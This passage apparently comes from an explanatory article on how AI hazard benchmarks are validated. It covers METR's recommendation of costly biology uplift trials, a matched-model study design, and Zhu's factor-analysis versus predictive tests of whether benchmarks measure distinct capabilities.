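In a post, METR recommends running large trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, according to METR, so adding a model is straightforward. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

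Even so, collecting data on 70 models for the regression would take seven years if researchers ran two trials a year and each gave separate results for five models. By then, most of the early models would be long out of use. The trials would also need about 5,400 people if each model's group were the size of Hong and colleagues' AI group.

Comparing two matched models would be far cheaper. The researchers could take two versions of one model with equal general capability but very different hazard scores, and assign each participant to one version. They could create such a pair by, for example, filtering hazardous biology out of one version's training data. If people with the unfiltered version did better, the hazard score would have predicted a difference in real help that general capability did not. The study would need about 200 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference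 as large as the one in the cell-growing task.

### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Without laboratory outcomes, evaluators have to rely on the scores, and two reasonable ways of analyzing them can give opposite answers. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu's four benchmarks of professional work and tool use failed the structural test because they formed no factor of their own. But they passed the predictive test, because three factors predicted their scores better than a single average did.

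The data fell well short of supporting a second factor of any kind. Factor analysts measure the size of a possible factor by its eigenvalue, where 1 is the variance of a single benchmark. Before adjustment for release date, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, but it needed one above 1.57 to beat random data. Adjusting for release date didn't change the conclusion.

With the linear methods that fit best, using three factors instead of a single average improved predictions by a small but statistically clear amount. It lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores with a variance of 1.

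Zhu's explanation is that the tests have different thresholds. A new factor has to account for more variance across the whole table than chance would produce, which is hard to show with 96 entries. A small but consistent improvement in prediction is much easier to detect.

Passing the predictive test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The improvement was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks, averaging 0.048, so it showed that a single average misses something about benchmarks in general, without showing that the four were special. Zhu also predicted the new benchmarks from the old ones, whereas Sechrest's test of incremental validity requires the new benchmark to help predict something else. A hazard test that several ordinary factors predicted perfectly would pass Zhu's test but add no information beyond those factors.

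The choice of baseline also matters. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores, but the first factor alone explained 11%. An evaluator who used that factor as the general measure would have credited the extra factors with a very large improvement. Hazard tests should have to beat the best general predictor available.

Zhu suggests that a benchmark that passes both tests adds a new construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares structure that a single index misses, and one that passes neither measures the general trend of progress again. A cyber test that passes neither would be useless for attributing a rise in scores to security training, but it could still be the best available measure of whether a model can break into a network. The protocol assumes that some existing benchmarks are related to the new one. Zhu says a benchmark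 for a skill they don't cover, such as hands-on virology, needs to be validated against an outside outcome.
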